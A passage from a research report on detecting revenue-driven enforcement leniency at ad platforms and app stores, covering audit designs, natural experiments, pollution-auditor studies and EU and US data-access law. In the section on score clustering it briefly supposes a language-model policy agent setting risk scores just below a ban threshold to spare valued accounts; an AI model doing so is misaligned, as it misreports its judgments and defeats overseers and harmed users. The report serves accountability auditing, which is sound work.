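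The auditor relabels 3,750 ads from each part and finds about 712 high-scoring violations and 4 low-scoring ones. Each relabeled high-scoring ad represents 2.7 ads in the full set (10,000 / 3,750), and each low-scoring one represents 24 (90,000 / 3,750). With those weights, the estimated miss rate is about 20%. Without them it would be 16%, because the sample underrepresents the low-scoring violations that the operator missed. The 7,500 ads give about the same precision as 14,500 randomly chosen ads.

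Pinterest uses this approach every day. Dobi and colleagues report that sampling by risk score as well as by views made violations 6 to 11.4 times more common in the samples for three policy areas. Favouring high scores too strongly makes the estimate less precise, because a few heavily weighted cases then dominate it. In their simulation, an extreme version gave a margin of error 2.9 times as wide as the moderate one.

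The estimate is sensitive to the number of violations found among low-scoring ads, which the auditor samples most thinly. In the example, finding eight of these violations by chance instead of four would raise the estimate to 24%. If the operator's software scores large accounts' ads too low, more of their violations will be among these ads. The auditor can guard against this by also oversampling ads that drew complaints or that a separate classifier rates as risky.

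### Separating the cost of errors from revenue

Even a proven difference in thresholds could have an innocent explanation. Simoiu and colleagues acknowledge that police might properly search on less evidence when they suspect a more serious crime. An operator might likewise require more certainty before acting against large accounts because its mistakes would hurt more people. To test this explanation, the auditor can compare accounts that reach similar numbers of customers but bring the operator different amounts of revenue.

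The decision rule from the start of the report predicts what the auditor would find. In the table, stopping a violation is worth 100 to the operator. A mistaken block costs 20 for an account with few customers and 100 for one with many, and the revenue at stake is either 0 or 40.

| Account | Threshold if the operator weighs only mistakes | Threshold if it also weighs revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Few customers, no revenue at stake | 0.17 | 0.17 |
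| Few customers, revenue at stake | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| Many customers, no revenue at stake | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Many customers, revenue at stake | 0.50 | 0.70 |

An operator that is cautious only about how many people enforcement affects applies the same threshold to accounts with the same number of customers. If the threshold rises with revenue among those accounts, this caution can't explain the rise.

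A mistaken block can still harm two shops with equal reach by different amounts. Suppose each shop has a million customers, but one buys $5 million of ads a year on the platform while the other relies on television. A mistaken block would hurt the first shop far more, so the operator could still defend being more cautious with it. The auditor could reduce this problem by comparing shops that get a similar share of their sales through the platform.

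Auditors can also compare advertisers that spend the same amount but whose ad slots would resell at different prices. Suppose two advertisers reach similar audiences and each pay $10 a slot, but the next bidder would pay $9 for the first advertiser's slots and $2 for the second's. Blocking the first would cost the operator $1 a slot and blocking the second would cost it $8, even though both may depend on the platform equally. If the operator is more lenient towards the second, revenue is a much better explanation than caution. Finding no difference would not rule out leniency based on revenue, because the operator's staff or software might respond to total spending and ignore what a replacement would pay.

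Some differences between the accounts will remain unmeasured. Jung and colleagues calculate how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain the result, and an auditor can do something similar with thresholds. If an operator sets thresholds only by weighing mistaken blocks against stopped violations, a threshold of t implies that it considers a mistaken block t / (1 − t) times as bad as stopping a violation is good. Thresholds of 0.50 for low-revenue accounts and 0.70 for high-revenue accounts give ratios of 1 and 2.3, so mistaken blocks would have to be 2.3 times as bad for the high-revenue accounts. With thresholds of 0.50 and 0.95, they would have to be 19 times as bad. The auditor could compare those figures with the sales that similar advertisers lost when the operator suspended them by mistake.

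## Natural experiments and lessons from paid inspectors

Two advertisers may differ in ways the records don't show, however carefully an auditor matches them. A natural experiment avoids much of this problem. It is an outside event or rule that changes the revenue at stake without changing the violations, so the auditor can see how an operator treats similar accounts at two levels of revenue. If enforcement changes too, and nothing else changed at the same time, revenue is the cause. Usually something else did change, and the auditor spends most of the work ruling it out as the cause.

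### A spending level that brings protection

Suppose an operator gives an account manager and an extra human review to every advertiser that spends at least $100,000 in a quarter. An advertiser that spent $101,000 is almost the same size as one that spent $99,000, and a mistaken ban would hurt both about equally. If the operator misses 22% of violations just below the threshold and 34% just above it, concern about mistaken bans can't explain the jump. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design.

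The auditor needs each account's exact spending in the qualifying quarter, the date its protection began, and a sample of later violations confirmed by blind relabelling. By the formula in the previous section, detecting a jump from 22% to 34% takes about 220 violations on each side of the line, all from accounts close to it. It takes more if the miss rate also climbs gradually with spending. If the rate rises one percentage point per extra $10,000, accounts in the $100,000 to $120,000 band would average two points more than those in the $80,000 to $100,000 band even without a jump. The auditor therefore has to estimate the trend on each side and measure only the gap between the two trends at the line.

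Some advertisers above the line may decline the account manager, and some below it may get one as a favour. If 60% of those just above the line have protection and 10% of those just below it do, a 12-point jump in the miss rate comes from a 50-point difference in protection, so protection itself raises the miss rate by about 24 points (12 / 0.5).

Fraudsters who know about the line could produce a similar jump by spending a little extra to cross it. The accounts just above it would then include a larger share of skilled fraudsters, whose violations are harder to catch. Unusually many accounts just above the line and too few just below would reveal this. The auditor should also check that account age, country and type of violation don't change at the line, and that no other benefit starts there.

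The design fails if staff choose the protected accounts case by case. For example, advertising spending was only one factor in Meta's cross-check lists, and Horwitz's articles don't give a spending level at which an advertiser became a "High Value Account". There would also be no jump if an operator's threshold rose smoothly with spending, however lenient the operator was to its biggest customers.

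### An allowance that runs out

A team with a firm revenue guardrail may spare large advertisers when its allowance is nearly gone and return to normal enforcement when the next allowance starts. A half-yearly allowance like Meta's would reset in January and July. The advertisers are much the same just before and just after a reset.

To test for this, the auditor needs the running total of revenue lost to enforcement, the date of each reset, and the risk scores and decisions for confirmed violations. Small accounts provide a comparison because banning them uses very little of the allowance. The miss rates below are invented.

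| | Allowance plentiful | Allowance nearly gone | After the reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small accounts | 20% | 23% | 20% |
| Large accounts | 22% | 38% | 23% |

The miss rate rises by 16 percentage points for large accounts and 3 for small ones as the allowance runs out. A holiday shortage of reviewers might explain a 3-point rise in both groups, but the other 13 points must come from something that affects large accounts in particular.

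Seasonal changes are the main alternative explanation that could produce the same pattern. Advertisers spend heavily before Christmas and cut back in January, and scam rates dip during China's Golden Week in October. The auditor should check that the pattern appears at both the January and July resets, and that it is weaker in periods when the team had money left. A team's miss rate might also rise because it deals with the most obvious large offenders first and leaves the harder cases for later, but those cases would not become easier on the day of the reset.

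An unexpected drain on the allowance would be a better test because its timing has little to do with the season. Horwitz reported that four fraudulent campaigns Meta removed in 2025 had brought in $67 million a month. Removals like these would use up Meta's reported allowance of $135 million in about two months if they counted against it and no other advertiser took the space. The auditor could check whether Meta then became more lenient towards unrelated large advertisers.

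Finding no cycle would not clear the operator, because managers may have spread the allowance evenly over the period.

### A change in app-store commission

Apple's dispute with Epic Games has sharply changed what some apps are worth to Apple. A 2021 court order required Apple to let developers link to their own payment pages. Apple then charged 12% to 27% on purchases made through those links, compared with 15% to 30% inside the app, and few developers used the links. In April 2025, according to MacRumors (2026), the judge found Apple in contempt and barred it from collecting any fee on links in its US store.

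The position may not last. An appeals court upheld the contempt finding in December 2025 but told the judge to reconsider what Apple may charge (Bloomberg Government, *Apple Loses Appeals Court Ruling in App Store Fight With Epic*, 2025). Apple has since proposed a standard rate of 15%, with 10% and 5% for qualifying programmes (iClarified, *Apple Seeks Court Approval for 15% Commission on External App Purchases*, 2026). That dispute was still going on in late November 2026, when Apple had until December 8 to hand over a sample of documents it had withheld (Levytam, *Judge Orders Apple to Produce 3,200-Document Sample for Epic Games*, 2026). The Supreme Court will hear Apple's appeal on January 11, 2027. Until then, purchases through the links remain free of commission (Indie Tooling, *Apple's link-out fee is at the Supreme Court. Run your numbers*, 2026).

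An app that moves its American sales to its own website earns Apple much less, though its users and violations can stay the same. If Apple had been lenient with such apps because of their commission, it should have become quicker to remove the ones that break its rules. It is safer to group apps by the share of their sales that came from American customers before the ruling than by whether they added links, because developers chose whether to add them and the two groups may differ in other ways. Suppose Apple used to leave up 50% of violating apps with mostly American sales for 30 days after a complaint, and now leaves up 38%. For apps with mostly foreign sales, the figure fell from 48% to 45%. The estimated effect of the ruling is the difference between the two drops, 9 percentage points.

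This requires sales by country, proof of each violation, and the dates of complaints and removals, starting before April 2025. Apple has the dates, but outsiders can't retroactively file the complaints.

Apple might also treat apps more harshly because they took sales away from it, which would look the same as a loss of protection. Payment pages outside the store could bring new frauds and more complaints. Press coverage could also affect enforcement, since Apple removed many nudify apps in 2026 after journalists asked about them. Any of these could exaggerate the result. But Apple may be protecting apps from which it expects to collect commission again, which would hide a real effect.

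If a court allows a new commission, outsiders will have a second chance to test whether leniency tracks revenue. They could publish their analysis plan and start sending matched complaints about violating apps now, then keep sending them after the commission begins. Leniency that faded when the commission stopped and returned when it resumed would be hard to explain as coincidence.

### A fine that makes leniency costly

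A new fine raises H, the value to the operator of stopping a violation, without changing an advertiser's revenue. In the decision rule, this can help separate the effect of revenue from that of caution. The table shows two operators that start with a threshold of 0.95 and an H of 100. A new law then adds an expected fine of 100 for each violation an operator leaves up.

| Reason for the high threshold | Before the fine | After the fine |
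|---|---|---|
| Revenue (C = 20, R = 94) | 0.95 | 0.52 |
| Cost of mistakes (C = 1,900, R = 0) | 0.95 | 0.90 |

The fine outweighs the revenue at stake but is tiny compared with a mistake that costs 1,900, so an operator worried about penalizing innocent advertisers would hardly change its threshold. A steep drop in the threshold after a modest fine suggests that the operator wasn't protecting innocent advertisers.

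The auditor needs risk scores and decisions from before and after the law, for accounts at several revenue levels, and a realistic estimate of the chance that the operator will have to pay a fine. Totals are not enough, because a fine can also drive fraudsters away, and a government that introduces one is likely to act against scams in other ways at the same time.

### Taiwan's $180,000 threat

Taiwan passed a law in 2023 that required platforms to verify the identity of anyone advertising financial products. Meta asked for more time, according to documents Horwitz reported, and the regulators agreed but were unhappy with what followed. In 2024 they demanded verification of all advertisers and said they would fine Meta $180,000 for every unverified scam ad it ran. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed the company's profit in Taiwan, so leaving the market would be cheaper than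 disobeying. Meta rushed to verify its advertisers before the deadlines.

Before the rule, Meta estimated that about 18% of its advertising in Taiwan, worth $342 million a year, broke its rules against false advertising or banned products. Fines on 1,900 ads would have cancelled out that revenue. In practice, Taiwan has charged far less, about $590,000 in all of 2025. *Taiwan fines Meta with over $512,000 for lacking advertiser transparency* (TRT World, 2025) reports one fine of about $512,000 for 23 cases of incomplete information about advertisers, or some $22,000 a case. The threat of fines evidently had more effect than the fines themselves. Compliance was still imperfect. TVBS News reported that the authorities in Taipei flagged 1,763 ads, 1,686 for lacking proper information about the advertiser and 77 for staying up past the removal deadline.

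In Meta's own tests, verification immediately cut scam ads by as much as 29% in the few markets that required it, including Taiwan and Singapore. Taiwan's digital ministry told Reuters that stricter rules had cut investment scam ads by 96% and ads that impersonate people by 94% over about a year. Meta's 29% is the better guide to the effect of verification alone, because the ministry's figures cover particular kinds of scam and Taiwan also built an AI system to scan Meta's ads, opened a portal for public reports and set up partnerships with companies to detect scams during that year.

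The case is good evidence that Meta's enforcement responds to cost. Meta estimated that it could introduce verification in any country in under six weeks, but it waited in Taiwan until refusing became ruinously expensive. Its handling of blocked ads supports the same conclusion. When a blocked advertiser had also chosen other countries, Meta's systems showed its ads more often there. According to a March 2025 document, the revenue was "redistributed/rerouted to the remaining target countries", and the harm moved with it. Some unverified advertisers are legitimate, but Meta's staff had found that unverified advertisers produced twice as much problematic advertising as verified ones.

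None of this shows whether Meta had been more lenient towards accounts that paid it more. The fine was the same for scam ads from small and large advertisers, and verification applied to everybody. The published results are totals, so they can't show whether enforcement tightened most for the accounts with the most revenue at stake. The violations also changed, because some fraudsters will have given up when asked for identification. Meta could settle this by comparing its miss rates in Taiwan before and after the rule, separately for high-revenue and low-revenue accounts.

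Rerouting also distorts comparisons with countries that receive the rerouted ads. Suppose scam ads get a million views a day in Taiwan and a million in a neighbouring market. Verification cuts Taiwan's figure to 710,000, but rerouted ads raise the neighbour's to 1.2 million. An auditor who used the neighbour as a baseline would conclude that verification had prevented 490,000 views a day in Taiwan, rather than 290,000. A better baseline would be a country that the blocked advertisers had not targeted.

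### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Researchers have studied similar conflicts of interest among human inspectors for much longer, and in one case they ran a real experiment. In the Indian state of Gujarat, heavily polluting factories must hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. The factory chooses and pays the auditor, so auditors known for leniency get more work. Factories paid an average of about $480 for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about $800, which suggests that some auditors never took the measurements.

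*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment, run with the regulator, that changed these incentives for 233 randomly chosen factories, while another 240 kept the old system. For the first group, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat fee of about $900 from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'.

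Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. The reforms cut these false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new one, so the improvement can't have come just from hiring more honest auditors. The factories also polluted less once the readings became more truthful, and the dirtiest plants apparently made the largest cuts.

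Because the researchers introduced the reforms as a package, the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from central payment and how much from the repeat visits or higher fees. It is strong evidence that a financial tie to the inspected party causes leniency. But it changed who paid the auditors without varying how much each factory's business was worth to them, so it doesn't show whether they were more lenient with more lucrative clients.

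### Readings just below the limit

The auditors' false readings clustered slightly under the legal limit, as you would expect from auditors who wanted to pass a factory without attracting attention. Under the old system, 73% of their readings for soot and dust in the air fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, and 7% were over it. When the engineers measured the same factories, only 19% of readings fell in that range and 59% were over the limit.

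A cluster like this can have an innocent cause. Factories might clean their emissions just enough to comply, or the regulator might have set the limit at a level most of them could barely meet. The engineers' readings showed no such cluster, so Duflo and colleagues ruled out both explanations.

Risk scores could cluster in the same way below a ban threshold. Suppose an operator bans accounts that score above 0.95, and its records show these numbers of accounts.

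| Risk score | Small accounts | Large accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.93 to 0.95 | 210 | 360 |
| 0.95 to 0.97 | 200 | 60 |

Only the large accounts pile up below the threshold, so someone may be adjusting their scores to save them from a ban. To check this, the auditor must count every account as it was when scored, including those the operator later banned. A list of live accounts would show a sharp drop at 0.95 even at an honest operator, because the accounts above it have been banned. Skilled fraudsters may also cause a pile-up by testing their ads and leaving them unchanged once they get through, much as a factory might clean up just enough to pass inspection.

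An auditor can do the equivalent of the engineers' visits by scoring the saved cases again with an untouched copy of the classifier. If the large accounts now score above 0.95, someone or something changed their original scores. Relabelling the cases could also reveal the change, but more slowly. If large accounts scored at 0.94 are really fraudulent 97% of the time, and small ones 94% of the time as predicted, the auditor would need to relabel about 750 accounts of each size to be reasonably sure of detecting the difference.

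Scores are more likely to cluster just below the threshold when a person or a policy agent chooses them. An ordinary classifier computes its score without using the threshold. A language model given the rules and the threshold could assign 0.94 to an account it has reason to spare, much as Gujarat's auditors reported pollution readings just below the legal limit.

### Credit ratings and car inspections

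Credit-rating agencies offer closer evidence on how the amount of money at stake affects judgments. Many agencies charge the companies they rate, while others charge investors. Duflo and colleagues describe a 2011 study in which Strobl and Xia compared the ratings that one agency of each kind gave to the same companies. The gap between the two ratings was wider where the agency paid by companies plausibly had more business to lose. Because both agencies rated the same companies, differences in the companies' finances can't easily explain the gap, but an agency may also know its best clients better, which could affect its ratings.

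An auditor could copy this design by finding advertisers that run the same violating ad on two platforms but spend far more on one of them. If each platform is slower to remove the ads of its own big spenders, the ads themselves can't be the reason. The comparison only works if both platforms have the same rules on the violation.

Vehicle inspections show that the fear of losing a customer can matter as much as the fee. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), by Victor Bennett and colleagues, analysed about 28 million emissions tests at more than 11,000 garages in New York State. Garages with more competitors nearby passed cars at higher rates and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. Similarly, an ad platform might be most lenient towards advertisers that could easily take their budgets elsewhere, even if others spend just as much. The study didn't assign competitors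 at random, so it is weaker evidence of causation than the Gujarat experiment.

### Where software differs from an inspector

AI enforcement differs from paid inspection in several ways. An advertiser can't dismiss a platform's classifier the way a factory could dismiss a strict auditor, and the operator, not the classifier, earns money from leniency. Assigning cases to reviewers at random, as in Gujarat, would therefore do little good if all the reviewers worked for the same operator under the same revenue guardrail.

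Researchers can also detect a lenient inspector by comparing many inspectors who see similar cases. But an operator may run a single model for everyone, so there is no other model to compare it with, and one biased setting can affect millions of decisions at once. Repeating the measurement is also harder, because careful reviewers can disagree about whether an ad is misleading, whereas engineers with the same instrument should agree on how much soot leaves a chimney.

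Checks can also change the behaviour being checked. Late in the experiment, Duflo and colleagues had engineers make surprise visits to factories under the old system, and found tentative signs that auditors in that system became more accurate after a visit to one of their clients. This helps a regulator, because the mere chance of a check improves the readings, but it makes past leniency harder for an auditor to measure. An operator that notices the first check can correct a threshold everywhere within minutes, so the auditor should secure copies of the old scores, settings and decisions before the operator learns which cases will be examined.

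## What access regulators and researchers need

To get an operator's old scores, settings and decisions, an auditor must know what to ask for and have some right to get it. Nine kinds of record would be enough to settle most disputes about whether leniency tracks the operator's revenue.

| Record | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Risk scores before and after any adjustment | Whether someone lowered a valuable account's score |
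| Enforcement thresholds by account type, with dates | Whether the operator wanted more certainty before acting against valuable accounts |
| Every flag, action and reversal, with its time | How long confirmed violations stayed up |
| Overrides, with the person responsible and the reason | Whether staff spared accounts that the system had marked for action |
| Lists of protected accounts, with the date and reason for each entry | Whether revenue earned an account its protection |
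| Each account's revenue in the 90 days before a violation | How much the operator stood to lose by acting |
| The policy agent's instructions, tools, training rewards and past versions | Whether revenue could influence the agent, and how |
| Results of enforcement tests, including shelved ones | Which improvements the operator turned down, and what they would have cost |
| Documents that set revenue limits, and requests to exceed them | How firm the limits were |

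Regulators and researchers can use the scores, thresholds, actions and revenue figures to establish whether leniency rises with revenue. The budget documents and test results are better evidence of why it does. An operator might, for example, test two stricter rules, each on a random tenth of its accounts.

| | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Extra violations stopped | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Honest advertisers wrongly blocked | 300 | 100 |
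| Revenue lost | $50,000 | $600,000 |
| Operator's decision | Adopted | Shelved |

An operator that cared only about preventing harm and avoiding mistakes would probably have chosen rule B, which stopped as many violations with a third as many mistakes. The operator may have had another reason for shelving it, such as the size of the 100 businesses it blocked. But if the operator had run 40 tests and its decisions tracked lost revenue much more closely than they tracked mistakes, revenue would be the most likely cause. At Meta, an auditor could start with the tests of penalty bids, which measured both scam reports and ad revenue.

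Some of these records may no longer exist. A settings file may hold only the current threshold, and engineers may rewrite a policy agent's instructions every week. So the auditor needs the version history, or an order requiring the operator to start keeping one.

### The least access each test needs

The next table gives the lowest level of access that could be enough for each test. A vetted researcher is an academic whom a regulator has approved to receive an operator's non-public data. An independent auditor works inside the operator, with access to its staff and systems.

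| Test | Least access | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| Buying matched ads from large and small accounts | Public | Customer accounts, including agency accounts |
| Counting violations in an ad library | Public | Searches that the operator can't predict |
| Reporting matched pairs of violating apps | Public | Outside estimates of the apps' revenue |
| Estimating thresholds from removal and hit rates | Vetted researcher | Totals for each revenue level and country |
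| Blind relabelling | Vetted researcher | A random sample of decisions, with saved landing pages and revenue |
| Comparing scores and thresholds | Vetted researcher | Risk scores and past settings |
| Looking for a jump at a spending level | Vetted researcher | Exact spending and the date protection began |
| Swapping the revenue field in a policy agent's case files | Independent auditor | The live agent, with its instructions and tools |
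| Rescoring old cases | Independent auditor | An untouched copy of the classifier |
| Checking whether leniency follows a revenue allowance | Independent auditor | The running total of lost revenue and the reset dates |
| Finding out why managers chose a threshold or shelved a test | Regulator that can compel answers | Internal messages and interviews |

Outsiders can show under-enforcement on their own, but they usually need the operator's data to show that leniency tracks revenue. Agency accounts and Apple's change in commission are partial exceptions, because outsiders know roughly how the revenue at stake differs. The table describes what the law could provide in the EU, which has the broadest rules, but auditors and researchers have obtained much less.

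### Public records and paid audits in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) puts the strictest duties on services that at least 10% of the EU's population use each month. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, lists Meta, Google, TikTok and X among the companies that run these services. The list also includes Apple's App Store and Google Play.

These services must keep a public ad library. Some companies have tried to delay publishing details of their advertisers. Peers reports that Amazon won a temporary court order, but the EU's highest court overturned it, and that Pornhub and XVideos failed to get one. These were only interim rulings, but they suggest EU judges won't easily accept commercial confidentiality as a reason to withhold the information. But the law doesn't require ad libraries to include spending.

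The DSA also requires an annual independent audit. The operator must give its auditor access to all relevant data and premises. Under the final text, published by the Council of the European Union, the operator must publish the audit report within three months of receiving it. The operator may remove confidential information, but must then send regulators the full version and explain what it removed.

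*5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) points out that this year's risk assessments and audits measure how companies perform against the risks set out in the law, but don't address whether companies are keeping users safe. An auditor could confirm that an operator has a process for assessing scam ads without checking whether its biggest advertisers escape it.

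The operator also chooses and pays its auditor, as Gujarat's factories did before the reforms. The DSA forbids fees that depend on the result, but an auditor may still want to be hired again. Scott and Jahangir give one example of a firm that found against its client. FTI Consulting rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row, and rejected the company's reasons for not checking ages across the whole site. But Pornhub's refusal was already public, so its auditor could hardly have missed it. An auditor would need an expensive search to discover that a client lowers the risk scores of its big spenders, which the client would rather hide.

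The regulator, rather than the operator, could assign the auditors and pay them from a common fund, as in Gujarat. The EU already collects a supervisory fee from the largest platforms, capped at 0.05% of each company's worldwide net income. For a company with a net income of $60 billion, the cap would be $30 million a year. If three people each spent five minutes on each of 15,000 ads, relabelling would take 3,750 hours and cost $225,000 at $60 an hour. Money is therefore not the main obstacle, but taking the choice of auditor away from operators would require a change in the law.

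### Researchers still waiting for data

Researchers can also apply for an operator's non-public data under Article 40(4) of the DSA. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out the procedure, which opened in October 2025. The regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base decides within 80 working days whether to order access, but can extend that deadline. For most large platforms this is Ireland's media regulator, which counted 15 of the 25 designated services as its responsibility (Coimisiún na Meán, 2025).

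As written, the scheme suits an audit of leniency well. The regulation's examples of data that researchers can request include advertising prices, change logs for moderation systems, archives of moderated content and accounts, and the results of A/B tests, which give different users different versions of a feature. The list does not mention overrides, protected-account lists or an account's total spending, but it is not exhaustive. Messages in which managers set a revenue limit would be harder to obtain, because a platform could argue that they are not "data".

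The scheme has produced very little in practice. Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026 (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026). Some concerned advertising transparency. An EU official said that no researcher had yet obtained access (Brandstätter, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, 2026). Four months later, regulators had still approved no applications, according to a conference talk by the researcher Katrin Weller (reported in Bruns, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*, 2026).

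*If at first you don’t succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes a data request that was refused. Goanta, Iamnitchi and a colleague applied on the day the EU's application website opened, to study paid political content on TikTok around Romania's 2024 presidential election. They requested posts that users had reported and TikTok's internal guidelines for enforcing its rules, which an auditor of leniency would also need. The Irish regulator refused in February 2026 because the application failed five of seven criteria. For example, the team had not adequately justified the data and time periods or proved that it could keep the data secure.

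Some of the failures were procedural. All three researchers came from Dutch universities but did not prove their status, because their documents were in a language the Irish regulator doesn't officially use. So the refusal doesn't establish that researchers can't get access to enforcement guidelines. Goanta and Iamnitchi blame themselves for applying before the regulators had published guidance. They advise others to treat an application as a legal procedure and to involve their university's lawyers and security staff from the start.

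Researchers also have to describe data they have never seen, a problem Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the EU’s Digital Services Act Delegated Act on Data Access* calls the "data standoff". Before the press exposed cross-check in 2021, no outsider could have asked for its lists by name. Platforms must now publish catalogues of their data to help applicants, but Bruns describes those published so far as underdeveloped and highly superficial.

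### Privacy, trade secrets and help for scammers

A platform can ask the regulator to change an access order if it doesn't have the data, or if sharing the data would seriously endanger its security or its confidential information. Trade secrets are a fair concern, since a rival could learn a lot from a table of what each advertiser spends. Under the European Commission's regulation, commercial considerations don't automatically justify a refusal, but they may justify stricter conditions, such as letting researchers analyse the data only on a secure computer system.

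A dispute could extend the process to 145 working days, or about seven months, not counting the time for the platform's objection and the regulator's reply. After the initial 80 working days, a platform that disagrees with the regulator's reply has five more to ask for mediation. If the regulator agrees, the two sides have 20 working days to appoint a mediator and begin, and up to 40 more to finish. A platform can also challenge an order in Ireland under the appeal routes in its broadcasting law, according to *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, an explanation from the Irish law firm Matheson.

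Privacy is a stronger objection when the records include complaints from fraud victims or accounts run by individuals. The operator can replace names with codes and remove private messages, which most tests of leniency don't use. Replacing exact spending with broad bands does more harm to the audit. If protection begins at $100,000, a band from $50,000 to $150,000 would mix protected and unprotected accounts and hide the jump in leniency at $100,000. Researchers can work with the exact figures on a secure system and publish only totals.

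Operators can also reasonably object that publishing thresholds would help scammers. A fraudster who knows that the ban begins at 0.95, and who can find out or estimate an account's score, could adjust the account until it scores slightly less. An auditor doesn't have to publish the current threshold, however. It would be enough to report that last year large accounts needed a score 0.30 higher than small ones to be banned, without giving either threshold. Researchers should agree in advance on what they will publish, because vetted researchers must make their results freely available, and Goanta and Iamnitchi's application failed partly because it did not explain this.

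The procedure also gives the operator early notice of a study. Once a regulator orders access, it publishes the research topic, the platform's name and a description of the data. Researchers should therefore mainly request records of decisions made before they applied, and ask the regulator to make sure the operator keeps those records.

Researchers have had more success with public data, such as posts and ads that anyone can see. X limited access to this data through narrow eligibility rules, slow reviews, tight quotas and a ban on automated collection, according to Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*. The Commission decided that platforms can't use contracts to ban such collection by qualified researchers. In December 2025, it fined X €120 million for this and other breaches (Marsh and Seiling, 2026, *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access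 Under Article 40*). A court has confirmed that researchers can sue for public data in the country where they are based, according to Tech Policy Press' *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X’s Data*.

Access still depends heavily on the platform. According to Snurblog, X rejected about three-quarters of applications, while TikTok approved about three-quarters.

### The Commission's powers and its finding against Meta

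The European Commission can investigate without waiting for a researcher's application. It can order a company to answer questions, and it can interview people who agree to talk. It can also inspect business premises, copy records there, and require staff to explain how an algorithm works. A company that gives incorrect or misleading answers can be fined up to 1% of its annual turnover. Article 72, reproduced in Prighter's *Monitoring actions* (2025), lets the Commission order access to databases and algorithms and require a company to keep any documents needed to assess compliance. With these powers, the Commission could obtain all nine kinds of record.

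The European Commission has been investigating Meta since April 2024. On 3 December 2026 it announced its preliminary view that Meta had failed to protect people from scam ads. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) mainly criticises Meta for not properly assessing how likely or severe the risk was, including the risk from ads that use AI-generated images of public figures to promote investments, and for taking countermeasures that were too weak. For example, Meta lacked adequate measures to detect fake accounts that post large volumes of scam ads, and it gave users poor tools for reporting them. The risk stayed largely unchanged through Meta's first four annual assessments.

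The Commission based these views on Meta's answers to its requests for information, public evidence from outside the company, and complaints passed on by the Irish, Czech and Austrian regulators, among other material. Consumer groups had also sent it their own research. According to BEUC's *Meta fails to effectively tackle scams as EU Commission confirms consumer concerns*, Meta rejected reports about nearly 43% of the ads flagged as illegal. That figure depends on how accurately people flagged the ads, since Meta and its critics can disagree about what counts as a scam, as they did in Singapore.

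Meta rejects the findings. It told the Associated Press, in the article carried by ABC News, that it had removed 16 million accounts tied to criminal scams in the past year. It also said it uses advertiser verification and AI tools that detect ads impersonating celebrities. It can now examine the Commission's file and reply in writing before any final decision.

The Commission's findings concern risk assessment and countermeasures. It announced no link between Meta's leniency and its revenue, such as large advertisers escaping enforcement more often than small ones. Revenue-tracking leniency isn't a separate offence under the DSA, which requires countermeasures to be reasonable, proportionate and effective, so the Commission could win its case without comparing miss rates by revenue. A document showing that managers had rejected an effective measure because it threatened revenue would still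 help prove that the countermeasures were unreasonable.

A final decision could bring a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. Meta's revenue passed $200 billion in 2025, so the maximum would be at least $12 billion, far more than the $1 billion in penalties that Meta's staff had once expected. The Commission also wants Meta to adopt better countermeasures, such as verifying advertisers, training reviewers and exchanging warnings with banks. None of its suggested measures would require Meta to report enforcement by revenue level. The Commission could add that requirement to find out whether the improvements reached the biggest spenders.

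### Lawsuits, regulators and whistleblowers in the United States

American law has no general scheme that gives researchers an operator's private data. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, can order companies to answer detailed questions even when it isn't pursuing a suspected violation. In 2023 it sent such orders to eight social media and video companies, including Meta, YouTube and TikTok, asking how they screen ads for fraud. It could use a similar order to find out how often companies' systems miss violations, by advertiser size. The public might see only industry totals, because the law bars the FTC from publishing trade secrets it obtains this way.

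Securities law differs because it protects investors. A listed company must disclose facts that a reasonable investor would consider important. Accountants often start with a rule of thumb that an item under 5% of a financial total is too small to matter, though the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) warns against relying on that alone. Meta's internal estimate that 10.1% of its revenue came from scams and banned goods is well above that threshold. A revenue guardrail of 0.15% would fall below it, even though the guardrail is better evidence of leniency. Investors also have little reason to demand miss rates unless they fear fines or lost customers.

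Whistleblowers can reveal records that nobody knew to request. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, gave thousands of internal documents to the SEC and the press in 2021, including some about cross-check. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects when their information leads to penalties above $1 million. Employers can't lawfully use confidentiality agreements to stop staff from reporting to the agency. But whistleblowers can pass on only what they can see. An auditor can use a leaked document to decide what to request, then obtain the complete records through an official route.

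Lawsuits can force a company to produce such records through discovery, when each side must hand over relevant evidence. The US Virgin Islands sued Meta over scam ads in December 2025, soon after Reuters published its articles. *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists further suits in 2026 by the Consumer Federation of America in April, California's Santa Clara County in May and Rhode Island in October. Rhode Island alleges that Meta charged some suspected fraudsters more instead of blocking them, and that Meta's AI advertising tools sometimes helped scammers. Its examples include an ad for a supposed Alzheimer's cure that ran in more than 2,000 versions.

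These claims are still allegations. Rhode Island's complaint relies partly on the same leaked documents that Reuters described, so the lawsuit is not independent confirmation of the claims. New evidence would come from discovery, if the case gets that far.

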